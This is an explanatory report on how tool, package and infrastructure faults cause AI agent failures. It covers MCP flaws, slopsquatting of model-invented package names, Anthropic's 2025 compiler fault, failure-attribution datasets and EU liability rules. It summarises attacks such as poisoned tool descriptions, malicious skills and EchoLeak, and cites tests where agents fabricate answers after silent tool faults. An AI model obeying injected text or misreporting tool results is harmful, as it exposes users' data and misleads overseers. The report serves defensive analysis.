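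The project released a new specification on 28 July 2026. Its summary lists stricter authorisation and servers that no longer keep sessions, but no limit on startup commands. Process isolation for stdio is within the scope of the project's Security Interest Group, so a later change remains possible.

### Two accidental faults: mcp-remote and Asana

The package mcp-remote lets agents that can start only local servers connect to remote ones. It runs on the user's computer and forwards messages in both directions. If the remote server requires a login, it supplies the address of a login page, which mcp-remote opens in the user's browser.

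MCPowered's *MCP security best practices* explains the flaw, CVE-2025-6514, which affected versions 0.0.5 to 0.1.15. The package passed the address to the operating system's shell, a program that interprets text as commands. A malicious server could therefore supply an address that made the shell run a command on the user's computer. This could happen while the agent was connecting, before the model called any of the server's tools.

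JFrog disclosed the flaw. The blog AI Shield Daily (2026) reports a severity of 9.6 out of 10 and more than 437,000 downloads of the package. The protocol's security guidance now forbids applications from opening login addresses through a shell.

In June 2025 Asana, which makes software for managing work, found a bug in its tool server, which ran on the company's own machines. The bug could show one customer's data to another customer's users, and Asana took the server offline to fix it. The company described the cause as an accidental bug, not a break-in. It confirmed that data could have crossed between customers, but this doesn't show that any particular customer's files reached someone else.

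A server shared by many companies has to check, for every request, that the data belongs to the person asking. The protocol's guidance describes one way this check can fail. A server may give each user a handle, such as a number for a piece of work in progress, and then accept that handle from anyone. Asana didn't publish enough detail to show whether its bug was of this kind.

An affected agent might have requested its user's overdue tasks and received another company's. The model could have flagged the unfamiliar names to the user, but by then the other company's data would already have been in the conversation and perhaps in a saved transcript. Asana's customers also couldn't fix the fault by updating or replacing anything on their computers.

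### One weakness and many CVE numbers

A CVE entry identifies a flaw in a named product and usually lists the affected versions. This works well for mcp-remote, where users could look up one number and see which versions to replace. It works less well for the weakness that OX reported, because there was no agreement that the shared code was at fault. The results differed from one product to the next:

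| Software | CVE from OX's study | Reason or status |
|---|---|---|
| LiteLLM | CVE-2026-30623 | Fixed in LiteLLM's own code |
| Windsurf | CVE-2026-30615 | The attack needed no approval from the user |
| Claude Code, Cursor, Gemini CLI and GitHub Copilot | None | The user had to approve at least one step |
| LangFlow and Letta | None assigned | OX still lists both as critical |
| The official MCP code | None | Anthropic called the behaviour expected |

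OX's advisory lists 12 CVE numbers for its own findings and five more that other researchers obtained for related flaws. The shorter list in OX's announcement gives Bisheng and another product, Jaaz, the same number, an error the advisory corrects.

The CVE system can assign a single number to a flaw in a shared component, as it did in 2021 for a flaw in Log4j, a logging library used in thousands of products. The MCP project also has a procedure for flaws that affect its code in several languages. The maintainers who receive a report check the versions in other languages and try to release fixes together. But the procedure starts only when maintainers accept that there is a flaw.

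A company that checks its software against the CVE list would find an outdated copy of LiteLLM but miss a program its own staff wrote that passes a web form's contents to the official code in the same way. Even when a flaw is listed, it can be unclear whether it has been fixed. AI Shield Daily reports that Windsurf has fixed the flaw in its product, while OX's advisory lists every version as affected.

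This also makes CVE totals hard to interpret. Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* counts 99 CVEs published for MCP-related software in 2025. Forkast's later headline, *MCP ships 40 CVEs into a protocol about to lock them in*, gives a smaller number, so it must cover a narrower set of flaws or a shorter period. It isn't evidence that the software became safer. The totals also depend on how researchers divide their findings. OX's study, for example, added 12 entries for what OX considers one root cause. A serious failure may also give users no version to look up, as Asana's fault shows.

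## Broken updates and missing names: failures that begin without an attacker

Outside components can also make an agent fail when nobody has attacked them, as the fault in Asana's tool server showed. A change to a library can break the software built on it. A program can also refer to a package or extension that doesn't exist, and an attacker can exploit this because many registries let anyone claim an unused name.

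### Dependency drift

In *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI*, Shah, Morovati and colleagues (2026) studied why agents break in ordinary use. They collected 13,602 closed issues and merged code changes from 40 open-source agent projects on GitHub, then read a sample of 385 faults and sorted the causes into 12 groups. The largest group was data schema mismatches, in which one component produces data in a form that another doesn't expect. Dependency drift came second with 79 faults, which is 21.9% of the 361 faults counted across the 12 groups, or 20.5% of all 385 sampled.

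Dependency drift occurs when a project becomes incompatible with the outside libraries it relies on, usually because their developers change them independently. For example, crewAI, a framework for building agents, depended on uvloop, a Python library that doesn't support Windows. When a Windows user tried to install crewAI, the installer failed at uvloop and stopped, leaving the user without an agent. Pinning uvloop to one version would not have helped on an unsupported system. The term fits this case a little loosely, since Shah and colleagues describe a mismatch between the two projects and not a change in either.

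A pin would have helped in another of their examples. OpenAI updated the library that programs use to send requests to its models, and the new version no longer accepted a setting that Microsoft's AutoGen framework still sent. AutoGen's requests failed, although the model was working normally. Shah and colleagues put this fault in a separate group of 42 faults, called model interface instability, so the figure for dependency drift probably understates how often somebody else's update breaks an agent.

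Many of these faults are easy to recognise because the agent never starts, so they would not be mistaken for errors in the model's reasoning. Dependency drift caused 26 of the 28 failed installations in the sample and 18 of the 32 failed builds (attempts to assemble a program from its parts), which together make up 44 of the 79 drift faults. The other 35 appeared in different ways, some of which would be harder to trace.

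The sample is a limited guide to what usually goes wrong with agents. It covers only Python projects with more than 1,000 stars (GitHub's bookmarks) and at least 30 issues. Of the 385 faults, 234 came from frameworks and only 37 from finished applications. Shah and colleagues also excluded user mistakes and problems that nobody could reproduce. If a model mishandles one request in fifty, the failure is hard to reproduce and a framework's developers can't repair it, so such failures would often be missing from the sample. The 21.9% is a share of the faults that developers fixed, not of the failures that users experience. Each report also counts once, whether the fault affected one person or thousands.

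### A fault beneath the model

In August 2025 some users complained that Claude's answers had become worse. A notice from Anthropic, quoted by Willison, warned that users of Claude Opus 4.1 might have seen "lower intelligence", malformed responses or trouble with tool calls in Claude Code. Anthropic's public incident log gave the problem the title *Model output quality* (2025), which describes what users noticed. The cause was elsewhere. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) blames three faults in the systems that run the models:

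| Fault | Began | Effect | Anthropic's correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests sent to the wrong servers | 5 August | Worse answers, affecting 16% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests in the worst hour | New routing rules from 4 September |
| Misconfigured servers | 25 August | Thai or Chinese characters in English answers, and obvious errors in code | Change reversed on 2 September |
| Compiler fault | 25 or 26 August | The likeliest next word sometimes disappeared | Change reversed on 4 September for Haiku 3.5 and 12 September for Opus 3 |

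The compiler fault affected the last step in producing text, in which a program called a sampler picks each token from among those to which the model has given the highest probabilities. On some of Anthropic's servers, the sampler ran on TPUs, which are Google's AI chips, and a compiler called XLA:TPU translated it into instructions for them. To save time, the sampler used an approximate method of finding the most probable tokens. For certain combinations of model and workload, that method returned completely wrong results.

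Suppose the owner of the design studio asks for the March invoice, and the model gives "March" a probability of 90%, "May" 6% and everything else 4%. If "March" disappears, the sampler has to choose from what is left:

0.06 ÷ (0.06 + 0.04) = 60%

The agent would then probably fetch the May invoice. Its log would show a clear request followed by a wrong tool call. An investigator with only the log would reasonably record a model error, even though the model had strongly favoured the right answer.

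A repair exposed users to the fault. In December 2024, Anthropic's engineers noticed that the most likely token sometimes disappeared, and they added a workaround. In August 2025, they found what they believed was the cause. Some parts of the calculation used less precise numbers than others, so they could rank different tokens first. The engineers fixed this and removed the workaround, which had also been hiding the fault in the approximate method.

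The fault was hard to find. Anthropic's tests missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, and privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read. The fault also came and went depending on which operations ran before or after it and whether debugging tools were switched on. Reports from users prompted the investigation in late August and helped engineers separate the three problems. Engineers eventually wrote a short program that reproduced the compiler fault. The same program gave correct results on ordinary processors, which showed that the fault was in the system running the model, not in the model itself. Anthropic then switched to an exact method of finding the most likely tokens.

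Anthropic confirmed the compiler fault only for Haiku 3.5. It inferred the effect on Opus 3 from users' reports and could not reproduce it on Sonnet 4. Outsiders can't check the post-mortem because they have no access to the servers, and Anthropic had a reason to deny the suspicion that it had weakened Claude to save money. But Anthropic gave a detailed account and admitted several mistakes, which makes the post-mortem more credible.

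Similar complaints in 2026 had a cause in software built on top of the model. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces them to three changes in Claude Code and two related products, all resolved by 20 April. Developers who called the model directly through Anthropic's programming interface were unaffected.

Users can sometimes make a similar comparison by sending the same requests to the same model through a different service. In 2025, two of the three faults never reached the versions of Claude offered through Amazon and Google. A company that compared the services could have learned that something other than the trained model was at fault, though it would have needed many requests because the difference appeared only occasionally.

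### Package names that models invent

Some failures start when a language model recommends a package that doesn't exist, because it builds a plausible name from patterns in its training instead of looking it up. If an attacker registers that name, the next developer or agent to follow the recommendation installs the attacker's code. Security writers call this slopsquatting, a term that Seth Larson of the Python Software Foundation introduced in April 2025, according to Root.cz's *Pětina balíčků nabízených AI neexistuje. Útočníci je vytvoří a doplní malwarem*.

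The first large study, *We Have a Package for You!* by Spracklen and colleagues, appeared as a preprint in June 2024. The researchers gave 16 models about 40,000 programming questions, half from Stack Overflow and half written by a language model. They collected 576,000 pieces of Python and JavaScript code and checked the recommended packages against the names listed on PyPI and npm. According to Mynavi News' *AIが「存在しないパッケージ」を推薦、20万種類超を確認 新たな攻撃の入口に* (2026), 440,445 of about 2.23 million recommendations (19.7%) named a package that didn't exist.

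That figure mostly reflects the open models of the time, which averaged 21.7%, while the commercial ones averaged 5.2%. The researchers also repeated prompts ten times to see whether the same invented names came back. Root.cz reports that 43% of the names appeared in every run and 39% never appeared again. An attacker needs names that recur, because a name that a model invents only once will probably never bring a victim.

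*The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (Churilov, 2026) reports the newest measurements, from asking five newer models the same questions in April 2026. Between 3.6% (Claude Haiku 4.5) and 5.0% (GPT-5.4-mini) of the packages the models named didn't exist. The best model of 2024, GPT-4 Turbo, had scored 3.59%, so the best commercial models had not improved. The large gap between open and commercial models had closed, at least for DeepSeek V3.2, the only open model tested.

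Earlier versions of Churilov's paper gave a range of 4.6% to 6.1%. The rates fell by about a fifth in November 2026, after Churilov checked each name against the live registries and removed those wrongly counted as mistakes. Many of the removed names came from correct code, because a Python program can import a package under a different name from the one used to install it. For example, a program imports "cv2" after the user has installed "opencv-python" (Raj and Sahu, 2026, *Names Can Hurt*). The 2024 study extracted names in much the same way, so some of its errors were probably of this kind too. Comparing its uncorrected rates with Churilov's corrected ones therefore overstates how much the newer models have improved.

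Smaller models still do much worse. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) reports that eight models, including some small enough to run on a laptop, invented 24.7% of the Python packages they recommended. Giving them retrieved information cut the rate to 11.5%.

How often a model invents a package also depends on the prompt. In tests of coding models that run on a user's own machine, Raj and Sahu found hallucination rates of 0% to 10% on routine tasks and 40% to 73% on prompts designed to tempt the model into inventing a package. *Importing Phantoms* (2025) classes these as natural and induced hallucinations. Only the natural rate is a good guide to how often models invent packages in ordinary use.

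*WildCode Revisited* (2025), which used questions from real chats, found that newer models invent fewer names and that most of the names they invent appear only once. Churilov's results only partly agree with this. All five models produced 104 of the 2,282 invented names. These shared names are the most useful to an attacker, because registering one could reach customers of several companies. Churilov suggests that the models learned them from the same web pages, where people often refer to a package by an informal name.

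These rates all leave out cases where the model recommends a package that exists but does something else. *Slopsquatting* (Schipper, 2026) describes a model recommending "tabula" for extracting tables from PDF files. The right package is "tabula-py", while "tabula" formats text tables and was last updated in 2012. A test that only checks whether a name exists would count this recommendation as correct.

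The usual advice to check that a package exists before installing it has the same weakness. The check only works while the name is unclaimed, when installation would fail anyway, and it passes once an attacker has registered the name.

### How much harm has followed

There is much less evidence of harm than of invented names. Over about six months, people registered 25 of Churilov's 2,282 names, or 1.1%. One package contained malware, which npm removed. Two were empty, and Churilov didn't inspect the contents of the other 22, so more than one may have been malicious. The models also recommended at least 23 names that had hosted malware before the test. The attackers may not have got those names from a model, because people also confuse and mistype package names.

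The malicious npm package unused-imports shows how hard it is to tell whether an attack exploits a model's mistake or a developer's. Xygeni's *Slopsquatting Attacks* says models invented the name in place of eslint-plugin-unused-imports, while DZone's *Slopsquatting supply chain attack* says the attacker registered it to catch developers who confuse the two names. Xygeni also treats the package's 233 weekly downloads in early 2026 as a sign that people were still falling victim to it. But npm had already replaced its contents with a placeholder under a security hold, so those downloads show demand for the name, not infections.

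In October 2025 Koi linked the package names used in PhantomRaven, a campaign of malicious packages, to slopsquatting. PhantomRaven is probably the best candidate for a large slopsquatting attack, although you can't tell from a suspicious name whether a model or a person chose it in any particular installation.

Other well-known cases are experiments. A researcher at Lasso Security registered huggingface-cli, a package name that models kept inventing, and his empty package received more than 30,000 downloads in three months. *'HalluSquatting' Turns AI Hallucinations Into Botnet Delivery Mechanism* (Kovacs, 2026) describes a demonstration in which researchers used invented names to run code through popular AI assistants.

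In January 2026 Charlie Eriksen of the security company Aikido found agents trying to install react-codeshift, a package that didn't exist. A model had apparently combined the names of two real tools, jscodeshift and react-codemod, while writing instructions for a skill. Developers copied the skill, and the name spread to 237 GitHub repositories. Eriksen registered the package name before an attacker could.

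The first model invented the package name, but the agents that later tried to install the package were following instructions in a skill their users had chosen. For those users, the invented name was a fault in a component. Switching to a model that never invents names would not have removed the instruction from the skill.

Documents that companies publish for agents can also name packages that nobody has registered. The News International's *AI coding agents can be tricked in under an hour, researchers find* (2026) describes such files on company websites. Researchers registered one of the names, and within an hour a coding agent at a Fortune 500 company had contacted their server. The agent had read the name in the documentation rather than making it up.

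### Extensions missing from the marketplace

Koi found the same opening in products where no model had chosen the name. Cursor, Windsurf, Google's Antigravity and Trae are editors built from the code of Microsoft's VS Code, and they inherited its list of recommended extensions. The list was written for Microsoft's marketplace, but these editors use Open VSX, where some of the recommended extensions had never been published.

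According to The Hacker News (2026), the editors made these recommendations when a user opened a particular type of file or when they detected a certain program on the user's computer. A developer with the PostgreSQL database installed, for example, would see a recommendation for a PostgreSQL extension. If an attacker had claimed the missing name on Open VSX, clicking that recommendation would have installed the attacker's code.

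Koi claimed six of the names itself and published empty extensions under them. More than 1,000 developers installed these, although they had no icons and were described as placeholders. Evidently, people can trust their editor's recommendations as readily as an agent trusts a skill.

The vendors could fix this fault by deleting entries from a list. Koi reported it in late November 2025, and Cursor had fixed it by 1 December. Google twice closed the report without action, then accepted it on 26 November and finished fixing it on 1 January 2026. Windsurf never replied. Koi also worked with the Eclipse Foundation to check the other names on the lists.

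In the summer of 2026, the security company Pluto Security found that strangers had claimed missing names on a larger scale, republishing 150 popular extensions on Open VSX under their original names. When a developer moves from VS Code to one of these editors and imports their extensions, the new editor looks up each name on Open VSX and downloads whatever it finds, instead of copying the files. In Pluto's tests, Cursor and Windsurf gave no warning when they imported an extension published under a claimed name.

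None of the 150 contained harmful code, but many of the copies would run every time the editor started, and their publishers could have added malware in an update. Open VSX removed the copies after Pluto reported them. The original extensions had 46 million installs in Microsoft's marketplace, but that doesn't measure how many people received a copy. Pluto's harmless test extension, published under another unclaimed name, had 288 downloads in six days.

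### What blaming the model leaves out

An invented package and a missing extension lead to the same attack. Software or text that the user trusts supplies a name, nobody owns the name, and a stranger claims it. The cases differ in where the name came from:

| Source of the name | Who could correct it | Would a flawless model have prevented the risk? |
|---|---|---|
| A model's own recommendation | The model's vendor | Yes |
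| A skill containing react-codeshift | The skill's author and everyone who copied it | Only if it had written the skill |
| Company documentation | The company | Not unless it could tell that the package was unofficial |
| An inherited list of extensions | The editor's vendor | No |
| A list of extensions to import | The editor's vendor | No |

The model's errors explain why certain package names keep appearing and why they reach so many people at once. Giving the model access to a current package list is therefore useful. But the errors don't explain why a stranger can claim one of those names and have code running on someone else's machine minutes later. The editors had the same problem without a model, so a better model can't be the whole solution.

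Registries can block some of these attacks, wherever the name came from. Churilov sent an earlier list of shared names to PyPI's security team. PyPI's existing rules already blocked most of the Python names but left 41 open to registration. Socket judged that outsiders could register 12 of the 18 npm names. Registries can't reserve every name a model might invent, since the 2024 study alone found more than 205,000, but a person could review the 104 names that all five models share.

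## What the cases share and how a cause is traced

In most of the cases so far, the harm did not depend on a bad decision by the model:

| Case | Part at fault | Route | Were the model's decisions in the causal path? | Who found it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| postmark-mcp | Package code | Code | Only an ordinary tool call | Koi, by monitoring package changes |
| ClawHub skills | Instructions and scripts | Both | In some skills | Koi, Antiy and other security companies |
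| Poisoned tool descriptions | Tool description | Text | Yes | Researchers, in their own experiments |
| Cline 2.3.0 | Release process and npm token | Code for users, probably text upstream | Probably upstream, not on users' machines | Adnan Khan found the weakness |
| agent-framework | Published package | Code | No | Unclear; PyPI quarantined it |
| LiteLLM | Published package | Code | No | A user whose machine crashed |
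| Claude Code in Cursor | Marketplace's copy | Code | No | Phorion, from activity on users' computers |
| Commands in MCP settings | Startup code and the web forms connected to it | Code | Usually not | OX Security |
| Asana's tool server | Server code | Code, by accident | Only an ordinary request | Asana |
| Claude's compiler fault | Software that runs the model | Code, by accident | Yes, but the fault altered them | Users who complained, then Anthropic |
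| react-codeshift | A skill that names a missing package | Text, then code if someone claims the name | Only in following the skill | Aikido |

The altered components usually kept performing their normal functions, so users had no wrong answers to report. The known discoveries came from a package monitor, a crashed machine, activity on users' computers and researchers reading code. None began with someone reading an agent's transcript. Accidental faults were easier to notice because nobody had tried to hide them, but they could look like model errors, as the compiler fault did.

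Even after defenders had revoked a credential or removed a release, the attackers in the Cline, agent-framework and Cursor cases could still publish.

The cases differ in what an investigator can still examine. A package stays on the user's machine until someone removes it, so anyone can compare it with a clean copy, but the earlier version of a remote server may be gone. The cases also differ in how much of the malicious content reached the model. A poisoned tool description reaches the model in full, but the line added to postmark-mcp was never part of its input.

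### Evidence from inside and outside the agent

To tell a tool fault from a model fault, an investigator has to compare what the model knew with what the tool did. Four records matter most:

1. The exact version of each component, preferably with a content hash, because an altered copy can carry an ordinary version number.
2. The tool's description as the model saw it that day, because without it the effect of a poisoned description can look like the model's own error.
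3. The full call and the full reply. A harness may shorten a long reply before the model reads it, so the log should keep both forms.
4. Network and service records from outside the agent. A component can leave things out of its own log, but it can't edit the records of a firewall or a mail provider.

These records don't replace one another. Postmark's delivery records, for example, could show the extra recipient that a firewall's log would miss.

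Experiments support keeping a record of the model's input as well as its output. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 220 failed runs from three agent systems and asked language models to find the cause of each failure. The models named the right step 17% of the time when given only the agents' outputs, and 30% of the time when also given the inputs and a description of the system. Their accuracy at naming the responsible part of the system rose from 54% to 66%.

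For each tool call, Chen and colleagues recorded the tool's name, inputs, outputs and status. These records are enough to find many mistakes, but they would miss an address that a mail server added in its own code.

An agent's own comments on a tool are weak evidence. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* reports tests in which researchers made tools fail on purpose. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026) gives these rates at which agents treated something as a problem:

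| What the tool did | Agents reported or treated it as a problem |
|---|---|
| Returned an explicit error | 91.3% |
| Returned a plausible wrong value | 58.8% |
| Worked normally | 26.8% |

So an agent may receive bad data without raising a concern, or complain about a tool that works. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) describes similar tests with nine types of fault, in which the type of fault affected how an agent failed more than the model did. A made-up answer after a silent tool fault therefore isn't good evidence that the model is worse than others.

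### One wrong balance and two explanations

Suppose the owner of the design studio asks her assistant on 3 April 2026 to remind a dental practice what it owes. The practice had owed £4,150 but paid £900 on 20 March, so it now owes £3,250. The assistant sends a reminder for £4,150, and the practice complains.

The transcript shows that the model called a bookkeeping tool with the practice's name and the date "03/04/2026". The tool returned a balance of £4,150, and the model copied that figure into the email. The tool's description reads "a client's unpaid balance on a given date" but doesn't specify a date format.

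The tool evidently read the date as 4 March, before the payment. Two plausible explanations fit the whole transcript. The tool may always have read dates with the month first, in which case the model wrote the date in the wrong order. Or the tool may have read dates with the day first until a recent update reversed the order.

An investigator can separate them by testing the tool without the model. She sets up a clean copy on an isolated machine, with the studio's accounts as they stood on 3 April, and sends exactly the same call. She does this once with version 1.5.0, which was running that day, and once with version 1.4.2, which it had replaced:

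| Version 1.4.2 replies | Version 1.5.0 replies | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| £3,250 | £4,150 | The update changed how the tool reads dates |
| £4,150 | £4,150 | The tool always read dates this way, and the model used the wrong order |
| £3,250 | £3,250 | The studio's installed copy, settings or data differed from the clean copy |

She gets £3,250 from the old version and £4,150 from the new one, so the update is at fault. The model still contributed, because it could have written "3 April 2026", and so did the tool's author, who left the date format out of the description. But a new model that wrote dates in the same ordinary British way would have repeated the mistake.

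If she had got £3,250 from both versions, she would next have compared the hash of the studio's copy with the registry's. A mismatch would have suggested tampering.

The test works because she keeps the model's call fixed. She would learn much less from running the whole agent again, because the result can change for reasons unrelated to the tool. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, two fault-free runs of the same task ended in the same state only 63.3% of the time. Chen and colleagues found that letting their system re-run the agent from a suspected step raised its accuracy at naming the step only slightly, from 30.3% to 33.3%.

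Testing in a clean copy also has limits. Malicious code may do nothing until it finds a real credential or reaches its author's server. A remote tool may have changed since the failure, and the studio can't install an earlier version of a service it doesn't run. If the tool sends email or moves money, the investigator also needs a stand-in for the outside service, or the test will repeat the harm.

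### Automated failure attribution

Reading long transcripts is slow, so researchers have tried giving the job to language models. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) called this automated failure attribution in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* and published a dataset for it, Who&When. The dataset has 184 failed runs from 127 systems in which agents with different roles usually share a task. An algorithm assembled 126 of the systems, and people designed the other, Magentic-One.

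Three experts spent about 84 hours labelling the runs. For each run they named one responsible agent and the step at which it made the "decisive error". Zhang and colleagues define this with a variable Z, which is 1 if a run fails and 0 if it succeeds. Take a failed run, replace the action of agent i at step t with a correct one, and let the later steps follow from it. The pair (i, t) is a decisive error if:

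Z(original run) = 1 and Z(corrected run) = 0

If several pairs meet this test, the earliest gets the label. The experts had to judge what would have happened, and each was unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels.

The researchers then gave the logs to GPT-4o in three ways. Showing it the whole log at once worked best for naming the agent, with 53.5% accuracy. Showing it one step at a time worked best for naming the step, but with only 14.2% accuracy, compared with about 11.6% for random guessing on the same average.

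Results have since improved. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports 72.3% accuracy in identifying the agent responsible for a failure and 52.7% in identifying the step, on the same 184 runs, ahead of seven other methods tested. The system first maps which steps used information from which earlier steps. It then marks suspicious steps, traces their effects in later steps and their sources in earlier ones, and asks a model to choose the step whose correction would have made the run succeed.

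In one example, an agent retrieved a correct table of film rankings. Another agent then left out a film when comparing two lists, so the final answer was one short. The system traced the error to the comparison, which matched the human label.

Part of the improvement comes from newer models. One of the 2025 methods, which repeatedly halves the log, identified the correct step 13.6% of the time on average with GPT-4o and 31.5% of the time when Deng and colleagues ran it with the newer GLM-5.2, although the two papers average their results differently. Even the best system picked the wrong step in 87 of the 184 runs, so investigators can use it to decide where to look first, but not to settle who was responsible.

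Deng and colleagues' accuracy in identifying the step was higher, at 80.3%, on 300 runs from a newer dataset, Who&When Pro. According to *ReCast* (2026), the dataset's creators made 12,326 failures by adding an error to a successful run and keeping only the cases where the run then failed. The labels are more certain because the creators know which step they changed, but this method may also make the errors easier to find. When GLM-5.2 simply read the whole log, it scored 69.7% on these runs and 17.9% on the original dataset.

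Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, found an extreme case in runs from one text-game agent in Who&When Pro, where the recorded reasoning almost always stopped at the faulty step. A rule that picked the last step with any reasoning, without reading it, was right 99.7% of the time, while GPT-4.1 scored 58.8%. Models trained on the labels learned this shortcut and lost 31 to 99 percentage points of accuracy when reasoning was added after the error. Models without that training lost at most 9 points. Deng and colleagues used general-purpose models, so the shortcut probably explains little of their result.

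As a simple precaution, *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) proposes subtracting the score of the best rule that uses only a step's position, such as "always choose the last step".

### Whether a tool can be the answer

A judge using Who&When's labels can't blame a tool for a failure. Each label consists of an agent and a step at which that agent acted, and the list of agents doesn't include the tools. The annotation guideline for experts who find no obvious mistake is to "decide one single agent in your mind", and the judging models get the same instruction. The experts did check things like whether a website lacked the information an agent needed, but if it did, they still had to name an agent.

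In the bookkeeping example, the task would have succeeded if the model had written "3 April 2026" in its call. The call is therefore a decisive error under the dataset's definition, even though the clean copy showed that an update had changed the tool. The definition covers only corrections to agents' actions, so it provides no way to compare them with a correction to the tool.

The postmark-mcp case would not enter the dataset. The client received the right email, so Z would be 0 and the run would count as a success. A dataset of failed tasks leaves out any harm done while the task succeeds, including most of the thefts in the table.

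Who&When Pro has the same gap for a different reason. Xu and Gao explain that its creators produced each error by adding an instruction to the agent's prompt, so every failure in it begins with an agent. Although *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (Yeh, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) allows several steps to share the blame, it counts a failure to handle a tool's error as the agent's mistake. This is reasonable for a developer who wants a sturdier agent, but it would mislead someone deciding whether to replace the tool.

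Some datasets are less restrictive. *AgentRx* (Barke, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) has a label for a tool that the agent can't reach, which would fit a server that was down but not one that replied normally while copying email. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) rejects the search for one fixed cause and compares a model's explanations with those of several experts. This approach suits cases like Cline's, where removing any one of several causes could have changed the outcome.

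Better labels would not solve the problem of missing evidence. Chen and colleagues judged that at least 21% of the Who&When failures, or about 39 runs, can't be reliably attributed from the recorded outputs, so a judge who must name an agent in those runs is partly guessing.

### What to keep and who has it

Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, propose what developers and deployers (the companies that run agents for others) should record so that investigators can find the cause of an incident. Their categories of cause are discussed later. They separate what belongs in an incident report from what a company should store and show to investigators on request, because full logs often contain private information:

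| Subject | Put in the incident report | Keep for investigators |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's activity | Redacted logs, or the parts that aren't sensitive | Complete inputs and outputs of the model and the harness, with times and session identifiers |
| The system | Exact model and system version, public documentation, settings such as the random seed | Training and design documents, and a log of changes for each version |
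| Each tool | Name, version, instructions, possible actions, access requirements and the user data it collects | What the agent tried to do, what the tool returned, the instructions the agent received, errors, and the tool's state before and after |

The rows on tools would have helped in several of these cases. Investigators could have used the recorded version to identify who had used an altered package, and the stored instructions to find a poisoned tool description. Neither record would show what a tool had sent elsewhere.

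Public reports rarely contain this much information. Ezell and colleagues cite EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let a malicious email make the assistant reveal private data. The public advisories described the flaw but not the logs or the defences that failed. Outsiders therefore couldn't tell whether the model had mistaken the commands hidden in the email for the user's request or had recognised them as malicious and obeyed anyway.

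Much of the evidence also lies outside the agent developer's control. When different companies make the agent, the server and the marketplace, each holds a different part:

| Evidence | Who is likely to hold it | Why it may be missing |
|---|---|---|
| The conversation, tool descriptions, calls and replies | The user's machine or the harness maker | Someone deleted the session, or the log left out the descriptions |
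| The model's inputs and outputs | The model vendor | The storage period ended, or the customer's contract rules out storage |
| The server's code and its own log | The user for a local server, its operator for a remote one | The operator changed the code or never logged the action |
| Uploaded files, dates and the publisher's account | The registry or marketplace | The publisher deleted the package, or the marketplace served a different copy |
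| Deliveries, logins and connections | The mail or cloud provider, or the user's employer | Nobody asked before the records expired |

No one in this table can reconstruct the whole event alone. The studio's owner could export her transcript and ask Postmark for delivery records, but she couldn't make a marketplace reveal who had uploaded a file. Users also know things that companies don't, such as which permissions they granted and which packages were on the laptop. Ezell and colleagues suggest that developers ask users to volunteer this information, as many software makers already do after a crash.

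Tracing a cause also depends on how long logs are kept. Ezell and colleagues reported in 2025 that Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years when it detected violations of its policies. They recommend a similar arrangement, with longer storage after an incident or in riskier uses. Thirty days can be too short to trace a supply-chain attack. Strangers could start Cline's bug-report workflow from 21 December, and the altered release appeared on 17 February. An investigator who began that day with 30-day logs would have had no records from before 18 January.

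Storing records for longer puts more private information at risk, as the break-in at Cursor showed. One way to limit that risk is to keep hashes and version numbers for longer than conversations. Hashes and version numbers contain little private information, and in the cases here they would often have been enough to show whether a user had the altered component.

### Causal and legal responsibility

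Investigators look for a cause so that someone can fix it. Courts decide who must pay for the damage, and that may be someone who made no mistake, as can happen under the European Union's new product liability rules.

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. All the altered releases in this comparison came earlier. The directive treats software as a product and allows a person to claim compensation for a defect without proving that the maker was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires.

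The maker of a defective component can be liable if the component made the whole product defective and the product's manufacturer had agreed to include it. The product's manufacturer is liable too, and the injured person can claim the full amount from either. However, the directive exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity.

Suppose a company sells a home assistant that organises family photographs and includes a free package that a volunteer wrote. A faulty update to the package deletes a customer's pictures. The package caused the loss, and an investigator would tell the volunteer to correct it. But the volunteer is exempt from liability, so the customer would claim from the company. If the company controlled the updates, it couldn't avoid liability on the grounds that the defect arrived in a later one.

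Several other provisions matter for agents:

- An attacker's involvement doesn't reduce the maker's liability if a defect in the product also caused the damage.
- A court can order a company to disclose relevant evidence, and it must presume a defect if the company doesn't, unless the company proves otherwise. A company that keeps no useful logs may also find it harder to rebut a claim.
- A marketplace that lets consumers buy from traders can become liable in limited circumstances, for example if it can't name a responsible company in the EU within a month of a customer's request.

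Most victims of the attacks described here would still get nothing under these rules. The directive covers injury, damage to property and the destruction or corruption of data. It excludes property used only for work, and data used for work even if the owner also uses it privately. The design studio couldn't use the directive to claim for copied client emails, although it might have a claim under a contract, privacy law or national law.

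It is unsettled whether the directive treats skills as products. Its introductory text, as reproduced by the legal site Lexaris, treats software as a product even when the supplier runs it online, but excludes information and "mere source code". A remote tool server could therefore count as a product. A skill made up only of written instructions might count as information, even though an agent acts on it much as a computer runs a program.

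The EU's Cyber Resilience Act covers security and not compensation. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report severe security incidents and vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting in products with digital elements. The European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page gives the deadlines:

| Report | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Early warning | 24 hours after the manufacturer becomes aware |
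| Full notification | 72 hours after it becomes aware |
| Final report on an exploited vulnerability | 14 days after a correction is available |
| Final report on a severe incident | Within a month |

Severe incidents can include introducing malicious code into a product, according to TechTarget, so the duty could apply to an altered extension or package. The Act's wider technical requirements follow in December 2027.

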